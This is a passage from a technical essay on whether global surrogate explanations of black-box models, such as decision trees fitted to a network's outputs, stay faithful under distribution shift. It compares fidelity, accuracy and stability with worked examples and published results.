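# Defining the robustness of explanations of black-box models under distribution shift

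## Black boxes, surrogate explanations and distribution shift

A global explanation of a machine-learning model is a simpler, human-readable model that imitates the original over all its inputs. Developers usually judge an explanation by how often the two models agree on the data they already have. The explanation is robust under distribution shift if this agreement holds when the data change, for instance when a hospital adopts a model trained at another hospital. This definition doesn't specify which changes count, how to measure agreement, or what exactly has to stay the same when the data change.

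The black box, $B$, is the trained model to be explained. People can query its outputs but cannot read its workings. Deep neural networks are the usual example, along with random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. Some models are opaque because of their size, and others because they are kept secret, such as the model behind the COMPAS score, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) finds only a few model types that the field accepts as readable: decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests, if-then rules, and linear models, which add up weighted features. Even these become unreadable as they grow. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can take in a linear model in which thousands of features matter.

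An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering all of them. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, produces local explanations. To explain why a classifier put a document in a particular class, LIME deletes words at random to make many altered copies, queries $B$ on each copy, and fits a small linear model that gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. The result is a short list of words that counted for or against the class, and it holds only near that document. A global explanation, $E$ from here on, has to describe $B$ everywhere. With local explanations, a data scientist has to check each prediction separately (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*), but can inspect a single readable model once. If $B$ computes something complicated, though, a complete description would be as complicated as $B$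 itself, so a readable $E$ is nearly always an approximation, better on some inputs than on others. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) gives this difficulty of describing $B$ completely as the reason so many researchers settle for local explanations.

### Fitting a surrogate

A global explanation of this kind is also called a surrogate. Fitting one is ordinary supervised learning, except that the outputs of $B$ replace the true labels. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning over explanations, includes an example that takes a few lines of code. The user trains a neural network, collects its predicted label for every row of the training data, and then trains a decision tree of depth three on those labels. The tree has at most eight leaves, so a person can read all of it.

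In general the procedure needs a distribution $P$, meaning a statement of how often each kind of input turns up in the original data, and an explanation class $\mathcal{C}$, the family of readable models from which $E$ may come. The developer draws inputs from $P$, queries $B$ on each, and picks the member of $\mathcal{C}$ whose outputs lie closest to those of $B$ on average. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, write the target in a form equivalent to this:

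$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E \in \mathcal{C}} L_P(E), \qquad L_P(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(E(x), B(x))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which grows with the disagreement between the two outputs, and $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}$ is the average over inputs $x$ drawn from $P$. The developer has only a finite sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so minimises the sample average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(E(x_i), B(x_i))$ instead. Restricting $\mathcal{C}$, say to trees of depth at most three, keeps the explanation readable. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also adds a second term that penalises large or tangled explanations, so that the fit trades some agreement for simplicity.

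For a shifted distribution $Q$, $L_Q(E)$ is the same average with $x$ drawn from $Q$. The fitting formula does not include $Q$, so a low $L_P(\hat{E})$ does not guarantee a low $L_Q(\hat{E})$. Lakkaraju and colleagues try to address this by minimising the worst loss over a set of shifted distributions.

The $P$ in the formula also may not be the distribution of real inputs, because developers often fit the surrogate on artificial ones. Bastani and colleagues had 404 training patients, each described by 384 features. After a few splits of a decision tree, only a handful of those patients remain on any branch. Their method therefore fits a mixture of bell curves to the real patients, samples as many artificial patients as it needs for each branch, and labels them with $B$. They still measured agreement on held-out real patients.

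### Accuracy, fidelity and the origins of the method

Surrogates grew out of attempts in the 1990s to extract rules from neural networks. Several of the early methods searched for rules that matched the network. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, recast the task as a learning problem and took advantage of the fact that a network, unlike nature, will label any input cheaply and on demand. Their next step was TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree. It first labels the training examples with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree by always working next on the node where agreement has most to gain, which it estimates as the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. Before each split it considers at least 1,000 examples, and where real ones are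 too few it generates more by drawing a value for each feature separately. (Two features that always occur together in the real data can thus come apart in the queries.)

Many rival methods needed a network with a special architecture or training procedure. TREPAN needed neither, and Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, already described it as using the network "as a black box", adding that it could work on other opaque models too. They also kept apart two measurements that still organise the field:

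- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's output matches the true label. A bail model's accuracy is the share of released defendants for whom it correctly predicted whether they would commit a new crime.
- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which $E$ gives the same output as $B$. The fidelity of a rule list that explains the bail model is the share of defendants whom both put in the same risk class, whatever those defendants went on to do.

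If $\ell$ is 0 for matching outputs and 1 otherwise, fidelity on $P$ is $1 - L_P(E)$. On a set of heart-disease records, the network had an accuracy of 84.5%, and the extracted tree had an accuracy of 81.8% and a fidelity of 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree had a fidelity of 85.7% and an accuracy of 87.6%, so it matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the network.

When outputs are numbers instead of classes, exact agreement is too strict a test, so researchers use a graded measure. A common one is $R^2$. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines it for this purpose as one minus the ratio of the average squared gap between $E$ and $B$ to the variance of the outputs of $B$. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and a surrogate that always returned the average output of $B$ would get 0.

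The basic method has changed little since, though the readable models and the solvers have improved. Software that finds provably optimal trees or rule lists for labelled data can also produce optimal surrogates if the user replaces the labels with the outputs of $B$, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes. Seppäläinen and colleagues instead generate hundreds of local explanations, keep a handful that together cover most of the data, and use those as a global explanation. On many problems five were enough. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fits surrogates to a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that grades student essays, and requires evidence of fidelity before anyone interprets the result. The best surrogates reached an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 0.95, but they were random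 forests, which people cannot read directly either, so the study needed a further technique to summarise them. More readable summaries based on theory fitted only moderately well.

Each of these numbers is measured on a particular collection of inputs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes this explicit by including the "use set" $U$ in its formula for faithfulness, and it would prevent some confusion if more papers did the same. A claim such as "this explanation has a fidelity of 94%" is incomplete unless it also specifies the inputs, for example "on these patients".

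### Two ways for the data to change

In a covariate shift, the distribution of input features, which statisticians call covariates, changes, but the relationship between inputs and true labels stays the same. For example, a bail model might be used in a new state where defendants tend to be younger and have shorter records, but where a defendant of a given age and record is exactly as likely to reoffend as in the original state.

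A label-rule shift changes how the true label depends on the input. Suppose a diagnosis model is moved to another county, where clinics test more readily for diabetes, so patients with the same recorded symptoms and history are diagnosed with it more often. In symbols, with $y$ for the true label, the first kind of shift changes the distribution of $x$ but keeps the distribution of $y$ given $x$, while the second kind changes the distribution of $y$ given $x$.

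Lakkaraju and colleagues used data from two such pairs of places: 31,000 defendants released on bail by courts in two US states, and about 22,000 patients from hospitals in two Californian counties. Real moves of this sort probably mix both kinds of shift, and it can be hard to tell how much there is of each.

The distinction matters here because fidelity does not depend on the true labels. If the rule for $y$ changes while $B$ and the distribution of inputs stay the same, $B$ becomes less accurate, but $E$ matches it as often as before. So only a change in the distribution of inputs can lower the fidelity of a fixed $E$ to a fixed $B$.

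Such changes can be mundane. Bastani and colleagues compared the patients of two healthcare providers and found that doctors recorded high cholesterol under different codes. The share of patients with the code for "unspecified hyperlipidemia" was 30% at the first provider and 18% at the second. For "mixed hyperlipidemia" it was 2% and 19%. The two groups of patients may have been similar in health. But so few of the first provider's patients have the "mixed hyperlipidemia" code that high fidelity on that provider's data is weak evidence about how $E$ and $B$ compare on patients who have it.

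### Why users need explanations that hold on new data

People use explanations of $B$ largely to judge how it will behave on data they do not have yet, such as whether it will work at another hospital or whether it relies on a pattern that will disappear. To see what $B$ does on data they already have, they can run it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help with that judgement. They trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first learned from the raw posts, the second from a version with many apparent accidents of the dataset removed. One was the word "Posting", which came from message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects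 (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw explanations of a few predictions from each classifier and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

Global explanations serve the same purpose as these local ones. The decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes model put patients over 50 with high cholesterol at low risk if they also had a fungal nail infection or any of several other unrelated complaints. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year and might have received advice on preventing diabetes. The pattern was real in the data, but a clinic that relied on it to stop preventive care for "low-risk" patients would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low.

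*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known case of this kind, which concerns asthma and pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, while logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.77. A rule-learning program trained on the same kind of data then produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

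The rule was statistically correct. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher than average. If a model that had learned the rule had decided who should stay in hospital, it would have sent asthmatics home, and they would have lost the intensive care that kept their death rate low. Using the model would therefore have caused a label-rule shift.

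The project dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. The asthma problem alone did not force the decision, since the researchers could have repaired it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature. But they worried because they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. The worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a readable model to one of the datasets and found the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the original study had not recognised.

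The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the asthma rule because the rule-learning program had. This was a sensible inference from the data, but it was not evidence about the networks. A surrogate fitted to a network's outputs would have been more direct evidence if it showed which features the network used, but matching the network on the original patients does not ensure this. The records also listed wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a surrogate might have matched the network closely by relying on features that tend to accompany asthma. A doctor reading it would then have found no mention of asthma and nothing to object to. The mismatch would show up only on patients who had asthma without those features, or those features without asthma. For this reason, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that an explanation needs high fidelity on the relevant shifted distributions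 as well as on the original one. They add that users often do not know in advance which shifts those will be, a problem that any definition has to deal with.

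## Why accuracy, fidelity and fidelity after a shift are different quantities

A surrogate that matches a model perfectly while relying on the wrong feature, as in the imagined asthma case, is easy to construct. Lakkaraju and colleagues do so with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are perfectly correlated in the original data. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they are always equal. The true label $y$ depends on $x_1$, and so does the explanation, but the black box tests $x_2$:

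$$y = \mathbb{1}[x_1 \geq 0], \qquad B(x) = \mathbb{1}[x_2 \geq 0], \qquad E(x) = \mathbb{1}[x_1 \geq 0]$$

$\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. On $P$ the two features always have the same sign, so the label, $B$ and $E$ are equal on every input. Both models therefore have accuracy 1, and the fidelity is also 1. Collecting more data from $P$ would not show that $E$ uses the wrong feature, because $E$ and $B$ differ only when the signs differ, which never happens on $P$.

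Suppose the features become independent and each is negative half the time. The sign of $x_2$ then gives no information about the label, so the accuracy of $B$ falls to 0.5. $E$ still tests the feature that determines the label, so its accuracy stays at 1. The two models agree only when the signs of the features match, which gives a fidelity of 0.5. (This figure depends on the even split. If each feature were non-negative 90% of the time, the signs would match on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of inputs.) Although $E$ predicts the label perfectly, it explains $B$ badly, and anyone who relied on it to decide whether $B$ would stay accurate after the shift would have expected no drop in accuracy.

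A label-rule shift has the opposite effect. If the inputs stay as they were on $P$ but the label becomes 1 when $x_1$ is negative, $B$ and $E$ are both wrong on every input, but they still agree with each other. A team that tracked only the accuracy of $E$ would wrongly conclude that $E$ no longer explained $B$.

| Data | Accuracy of $B$ | Accuracy of $E$ | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, $P$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
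| Features independent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Features independent, and the label now follows $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inputs as on $P$, label rule reversed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third row combines both kinds of shift. The two models' accuracies swap, and fidelity is the same as in the row above. How far fidelity falls depends on which shifts one considers. If $x_2$ always equalled $-x_1$, fidelity would be 0.

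### Two inequalities that connect them

The three quantities are different, but they are not free to take any values together. Take any distribution $Q$ of inputs with their true labels, and write $\text{err}_Q(E)$ and $\text{err}_Q(B)$ for the shares of inputs on which each model gets the label wrong. Write $\text{dis}_Q(E,B)$ for the share on which the two models differ. Error is 1 minus accuracy and disagreement is 1 minus fidelity. Then two bounds hold, which can be called the sum bound and the gap bound:

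$$\text{dis}_Q(E,B) \leq \text{err}_Q(E) + \text{err}_Q(B) \qquad \text{(sum bound)}$$

$$|\text{err}_Q(E) - \text{err}_Q(B)| \leq \text{dis}_Q(E,B) \qquad \text{(gap bound)}$$

The sum bound holds because $E$ and $B$ cannot both match the true label when their outputs differ. Every disagreement is therefore an error by $E$, $B$ or both, so the share of inputs on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

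The gap bound follows from two inequalities. If $E$ gets an input wrong, either $B$ gets it wrong too, or $B$ is right and the two differ, so $\text{err}_Q(E) \leq \text{err}_Q(B) + \text{dis}_Q(E,B)$. Swapping the models gives $\text{err}_Q(B) \leq \text{err}_Q(E) + \text{dis}_Q(E,B)$. Neither proof depends on the number of classes or on how $Q$ relates to the original data.

The sum bound rules out two accurate models that often disagree. If $E$ and $B$ are both 95% accurate at a new hospital, they must agree on at least 90% of its patients. The gap bound rules out a close match between models of very different accuracy. If $E$ agrees with $B$ on 98% of patients, their accuracies are within two percentage points of each other. With no disagreement at all, the accuracies must be equal. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, reach this limit with a method that converts a neural network into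 a list of rules with the same prediction on every possible input. Such a list has the network's accuracy on $P$ and on every $Q$, so no covariate shift can separate the two. (The method reads the network's parameters, which the user of a true black box cannot do.)

These limits can be far apart. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease experiment, the network's accuracy was 84.5% and the tree's was 81.8%, so fidelity could have been anywhere from 66.3% to 97.3%. The measured fidelity was 94.1%.

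What decides where the fidelity lands within the range is whether the two models make the same mistakes. When there are only two possible labels, a disagreement means that exactly one model is wrong, so

$$\text{dis}_Q(E,B) = \text{err}_Q(E) + \text{err}_Q(B) - 2\,\Pr\nolimits_Q[\text{both wrong}]$$

For the heart-disease data, this formula implies that the tree and the network were both wrong on 13.9% of patients. The network was wrong on 15.5%, so the tree reproduced about nine in ten of its errors. That share is more informative than the 94.1% fidelity for anyone who wants to understand the network.

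It also suggests a benchmark that is rarely reported with fidelity figures. If $E$ is the true rule, with no errors, both bounds give the same value, and the fidelity of $E$ equals the accuracy of $B$. When $B$ is 95% accurate, this explanation has 95% fidelity, although it contains nothing specific to $B$ and reproduces none of its mistakes. High fidelity to an accurate model is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that an explanation captures anything specific to that model. The heart-disease tree does well by this standard, since the true rule would have had a fidelity of only 84.5%.

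Both inequalities apply to one distribution at a time, so figures from $P$ put no limits on the figures for $Q$. This is why the correlated features can produce perfect figures in the first row of the table and a fidelity of 0.5 in the next. Using the inequalities after a shift requires measuring accuracy on the shifted data, which needs true labels that may arrive years later. Measuring fidelity directly requires only inputs and the outputs of the two models.

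### Evidence from surrogates of regression networks

Eshbaugh tested how much fidelity and accuracy differ when a model's output is a number. (The figures here are from the last of the paper's four versions, dated February 2026.) For each dataset, Eshbaugh compares a linear regression fitted to the true values, a neural network fitted to the same values, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. Fidelity is the $R^2$ between the surrogate and the network. Eshbaugh calls it the linearity score because it measures how close to linear the network's behaviour is.

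In a synthetic dataset used to check the fidelity measure, the true values followed $x \sin x$ plus a little noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4, a curve that no straight line fits. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98 on the true values, and both linear models scored about −0.01. The surrogate's fidelity was also −0.01, as expected if the measure works.

On the dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's predictions closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.92. On the actual costs, its $R^2$ was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the plain linear regression. So the surrogate was faithful to the network but predicted costs worse than a simple model trained without it.

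This does not violate the gap bound, which has a counterpart for numerical outputs. The root-mean-square errors of $E$ and $B$ cannot differ by more than the root-mean-square distance between the two models. A fidelity of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variance of the network's outputs unmatched. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical distance between surrogate and network is the square root of 0.08, or about 28% of a standard deviation. The bound therefore allows the surrogate to lose more than the network's entire advantage.

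As expected, the surrogate predicted less accurately than the plain regression, since ordinary linear regression finds the linear model with the lowest squared error on the data used to fit it. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If both linear models were least-squares fits over the same distribution, the difference between them would be the linear part of the network's error, and it would account for the whole drop in $R^2$ from 0.78 to 0.67. Correcting that part of the error would then raise the network's $R^2$ by 0.11, from 0.87 to 0.98. It seems unlikely that training missed such an easy correction. Some of the gap probably has another cause, perhaps a difference between the samples used for fitting and for scoring. The result still shows that a surrogate can have high fidelity and predict poorly, but I would not take 0.11 as typical.

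An earlier version of the paper included another case, predicting the strength of concrete. The surrogate did not explain about 36% of the variance in the network's outputs, and the unexplained part seemed to contain nearly all of the network's improvement over plain regression.

Eshbaugh's last experiment adds a shift. It uses Californian house prices, with training restricted to the middle 80% of incomes and separate tests on the lowest and highest 10%. Eshbaugh's workshop poster gives the full results, where the errors are root-mean-square errors against the true prices:

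| Incomes | Surrogate's $R^2$ with the network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network at middle incomes but better than the network at the highest incomes, although its fidelity was almost the same in both ranges. The network had become much less accurate at the highest incomes, and the surrogate's predictions, which differed from the network's by a fair amount, happened to be closer to the true prices. The fidelity column alone doesn't show this reversal. The poster describes such explanations as high-fidelity, which overstates the fidelity of a surrogate that leaves a third of the variance unmatched. A closer match would have left less room for a reversal.

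The paper leaves open whether the surrogate fitted to the middle incomes was reused on the tails or a new one was fitted to each tail, and what the experiment shows about explanations under shift depends on the answer. The description of training on the middle and evaluating on the tails suggests a single surrogate, as does the remark that at high incomes the surrogate "continues to approximate" the network. But the formula defines the surrogate as the best linear fit over whatever domain is under study, which implies a new one for each tail. The paper also attributes the low score at low incomes to the network being highly nonlinear there, which would be the natural explanation if even a new linear fit had failed.

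If there was one surrogate, the experiment tests robustness, and the same explanation stayed about as faithful at the top of the income range but failed at the bottom. If there were three, the column shows how close to linear the network is in each income group, and the fall to 0.289 doesn't show whether an explanation stays faithful after a shift. I think the first reading is somewhat more likely. Even if it is right, part of the fall could come from a narrower range of predicted prices among poorer households, because $R^2$ divides the surrogate's squared error by the variance of the network's outputs within each group. The reversal between the two models' errors doesn't depend on the number of surrogates or on how $R^2$ is calculated.

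### Which uses need fidelity and which need accuracy

One might object that only accuracy matters, because patients want correct diagnoses. If the readable model gives more of them than the black box, it doesn't seem to matter that the two disagree.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, largely accepted this objection. At the time, researchers usually graded rules extracted from a neural network on four criteria together: fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training sessions, and comprehensibility. Zhou and colleagues had built an algorithm with two settings, one giving high fidelity and moderate accuracy, the other the reverse, and they could not use the four criteria to choose between them. The conflict is unavoidable whenever the network makes a mistake, because copying the mistake lowers the rules' accuracy and correcting it lowers their fidelity. Several groups had extracted rules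 that generalised better than the original network, and making those rules perfectly faithful would have reduced their accuracy to the network's.

Zhou proposed choosing the criteria according to the purpose of the rules, dropping fidelity if the rules are meant to replace the network and accuracy if they are meant to show how it works. Zhou regarded replacement as the main goal of the field and understanding as a secondary one. Bewley (2020) revived the argument for modern explainability research in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*. Bewley treats both goals as worthwhile and agrees that there is no sensible compromise between them.

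The objection holds when $E$ replaces $B$. If a hospital plans to switch off $B$ and let doctors use $E$, it should consider how accurate $E$ will be on the hospital's patients. $B$ was then a teacher whose outputs helped train the readable model, and there is no reason to preserve its mistakes. With the correlated features, the hospital would benefit greatly from replacing $B$ with $E$.

It is wrong about uses in which $B$ is still used to make decisions, and auditing is the clearest example. Suppose a court wants to know whether its bail model $B$ penalises young defendants. A rule list that predicts reoffending better than $B$ and does not mention age could lead the court to clear $B$ even though it does penalise them. The court would still use $B$ to decide their bail. An auditor who uses $E$ to determine whether $B$ depends on $x_2$ in the small example makes the same mistake.

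Another such use is predicting failures, where an accurate explanation can do harm. The reader wants to find the cases that $B$ will get wrong. If $E$ gets those cases right, a reader who takes its outputs for those of $B$ will miss the errors. Bewley therefore counts it as a bad result when the surrogate generalises better than the black box, because this may hide the black box's limits.

If $E$ and $B$ are both accurate on the new data, the sum bound implies that they mostly agree, so testing accuracy can establish high fidelity. But this requires labels from the new data, and the bound gives no guarantee when $B$ has become inaccurate, which is the case people most want warning of. Even when both models are 95% accurate, they may disagree on every input that $B$ gets wrong.

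A difference in accuracy can still reveal low fidelity, so Zhou goes too far in calling accuracy useless for understanding a network. By the gap bound, if the accuracies of $E$ and $B$ on the same data differ by 20 points, their fidelity on that data is at most 80%, which we can tell without comparing individual outputs. Equal accuracies don't imply that the models agree, since they may make different mistakes.

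Bewley studies models that act over many steps, and for these the choice of data matters as much as the choice of measure. In an earlier experiment, Bewley and colleagues fitted decision trees to car-driving programs. The largest trees predicted the programs' actions on unseen data more than 99.9% of the time. Yet when the trees drove the car themselves, medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest. A driving model's actions determine which situations it encounters next, so a small disagreement with the program can lead to unfamiliar situations and further disagreements. Replacing $B$ with $E$ can therefore cause a covariate shift by itself, and a fidelity score computed on situations that $B$ encountered does not measure fidelity after that shift.

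Fidelity should therefore be reported on at least three sets of situations: those that $B$ encounters, those that $E$ encounters when it acts, and those chosen because they matter, such as near-collisions. Bewley criticises Osbert Bastani and others for mixing these up in a 2018 project. They trained a decision tree on situations that the tree itself had reached, then analysed the tree to prove that the black box was stable. The proof may not hold for the black box if it encounters different situations when it is in control.

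Science is a harder case because even perfect accuracy and fidelity are not enough there. Researchers in fields from neuroscience to economics now train an opaque model on their data, explain it, and treat the explanation as a finding about the brain or the economy. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails. Neither accuracy nor fidelity measures whether the way the model reaches its predictions matches the process that produces the outcomes.

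In the example with correlated features, if $E$ is an exact copy of $B$, the rule $\mathbb{1}[x_2 \geq 0]$, its fidelity is 1 on every distribution. $B$ also has accuracy 1 on $P$, even though the label depends on $x_1$. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation like this can suggest a hypothesis worth testing if something outside the model supports it, such as established theory, evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon. Here the experiment would be to change $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed and see whether the label changes.

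## Keeping one explanation on new data versus building a new one

In the examples so far, someone fitted an explanation once and then applied it to new data. A hospital that takes over a model could instead discard the rule list that came with it, rerun the explanation method on its own patients, and see whether the same rules come out. Researchers use "robustness" both when the old explanation still works on new data and when rerunning the method produces the same explanation, although either can happen without the other. They also use the word for explanations that barely change when a single input changes slightly, and for models trained so that their explanations look alike across data sources.

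Terms for robustness are inconsistent, so it is safer to ask what stays fixed and what varies. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) lists four names, from four groups of authors, for robustness to small changes in a single input: stability, continuity, sensitivity and reliability. Let $M$ be the explanation method, so that $M(B,S)$ is the explanation it builds by querying $B$ on a dataset $S$. Let $e_B(x)$ be a local explanation of the output of $B$ for one input $x$, $d$ a distance between explanations, and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance.

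| Property | What stays fixed | What varies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer robustness | $B$ and $E$ | The distribution on which $E$ has to match $B$ | $L_Q(E) \leq \varepsilon$ for every $Q$ in the shift set |
| Refit stability | $B$ and $M$ | The dataset given to $M$ | $d(M(B,S),\, M(B,S')) \leq \varepsilon$ |
| Input stability | $B$ and $M$ | One input | $d(e_B(x),\, e_B(x')) \leq \varepsilon$ whenever $\lVert x-x' \rVert \leq \delta$ |
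| Explanation-matched training | $M$ and the training sources | $B$ itself | Choose $B$ to minimise its error plus $\lambda$ times the mismatch between its explanations across sources |

A hospital that keeps the rule list needs transfer robustness, and for a large shift set this is hard to get. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a modest reweighting of the data can expose a simplified explanation's hidden errors while $B$ stays the same. Take a region $A$ of the inputs where $E$ is wrong, and move a share $\lambda$ of the probability there:

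$$\widetilde{P} = (1-\lambda)\,P + \lambda\,P(\cdot \mid A)$$

Suppose $E$ has a fidelity of 98% on $P$, and $A$ contains exactly the 2% of inputs on which it fails. With $\lambda = 0.1$, disagreement rises to $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 = 11.8\%$, so fidelity falls to 88.2%. Unless $E$ matches $B$ everywhere, some shift will lower its fidelity, so a sensible robustness requirement has to specify which shifts it covers.

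Input stability doesn't involve distributions. It means that similar inputs get similar explanations, for example two patients who differ only by a month in age. This is a reasonable goal, but $B$ may treat the two patients very differently, in which case faithful explanations must differ too. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that naively minimising sensitivity to the input leads to a constant, trivial explanation. Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict, though. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that the right amount of smoothing can improve both in local explanations. Input stability still gives the hospital no assurance about patients unlike those in the original data.

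### Stable but unfaithful, faithful but unstable

A method that returns the rule "everyone is low risk" for every dataset has perfect refit stability, since $d(M(B,S), M(B,S')) = 0$ for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$. If $B$ puts 90% of the original patients and 60% of the new ones at low risk, the rule's fidelity falls from 90% to 60%, and it never identifies a high-risk patient.

Any score that rewards only stability will give such a method a perfect score. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define a family of scores of the form $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation under some disturbance, such as input noise, a model update or the passage of time. A constant explainer they tested scored a perfect 1.0 for stability over time, but a linear model built on the features it ranked highest explained none of the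 variance in the outcome. A standard method that multiplies each feature by the model's gradient scored only 0.21 for stability, but the linear model built on its top features reached an $R^2$ of 0.87. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The constant explainer's result supports "not sufficient", but "necessary" is harder to reconcile with this comparison, because the least stable explainer was also the most useful.

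A method can also be stable on the original data and still return an explanation that fails on new data. Take the two features that are always equal on $P$, where $B$ tests $x_2$. A tree-fitting program that breaks ties in favour of the first column will return $\mathbb{1}[x_1 \geq 0]$ on every sample from $P$, however large. Its refit stability on $P$ is perfect, yet the explanation's fidelity drops to 0.5 when the features become independent. Refitting on the new data would produce $\mathbb{1}[x_2 \geq 0]$. The change between the two fits would be a useful warning, even though it counts against the method's stability.

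*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the opposite case. One tree tests $X_1$ first and then, if it is true, tests $X_2$. Another tests them in the reverse order. Both return "yes" exactly when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both true. If $B$ computes the same function, each tree has a fidelity of 1 on every distribution, so both are perfectly transfer-robust. But a method that returns one tree on some datasets and the other on the rest has poor refit stability under any distance $d$ that compares the trees' structures.

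Such pairs of trees, which differ in structure but compute the same function, are common. McTavish and colleagues listed every tree of depth at most three whose training score came within 0.02 of the best, for several datasets. The COMPAS data gave about 12,800 trees on average but only about 2,100 different functions. For a dataset on whether people accept coupons, 666 trees computed only 55 different functions. The differences in structure can mislead a reader who takes the order of a tree's questions as a ranking of the features. Gini importance, a common score that credits each feature with how much its splits separate the labels, can mislead in the same way. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each is true half the time, whichever feature the tree tests second scores twice as high as the other. Permutation importance, which depends only on the tree's outputs, gives the same result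 for both trees.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for checking whether two trees compute the same function. It looks for a pair of paths, one from each tree, that a single input could follow but that lead to different predictions. If no such pair exists, the trees are equivalent. Comparing an explanation with the black box is much harder. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, deciding whether a tree computes the same function as an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case.

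If $d$ measures differences in output instead of structure, two faithful explanations must be close to each other. The sum bound applies with $B$ in place of the true label, so $\text{dis}_Q(E,E') \leq \text{dis}_Q(E,B) + \text{dis}_Q(E',B)$ for any $Q$. Refit stability still doesn't follow from the transfer robustness of one explanation, because transfer robustness is a property of a fixed $E$, and a method that produced a good $E$ from one dataset may produce a bad one from the next.

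Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how unstable refitting can be when $B$ stays the same. (This is not the Zhou who wrote *Rule Extraction*.) They trained a random forest on 569 breast-tumour records, generated synthetic patients, labelled them with the forest and chose the best surrogate tree of depth three. They then kept the forest fixed and repeated the other steps 100 times. With 1,000 synthetic patients per run, the most common tree structure appeared in only 11 runs.

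Their remedy is to query $B$ more often. Suppose that on the current sample the average loss of a rival explanation exceeds that of the winner by a gap $g$, and that the difference between their losses has variance $\sigma^2$ from input to input. The gap on a fresh sample of size $n$ is then roughly normal with mean $g$ and variance $2\sigma^2/n$, so the chance that the rival wins next time falls below $\alpha$ once

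$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{g^2}$$

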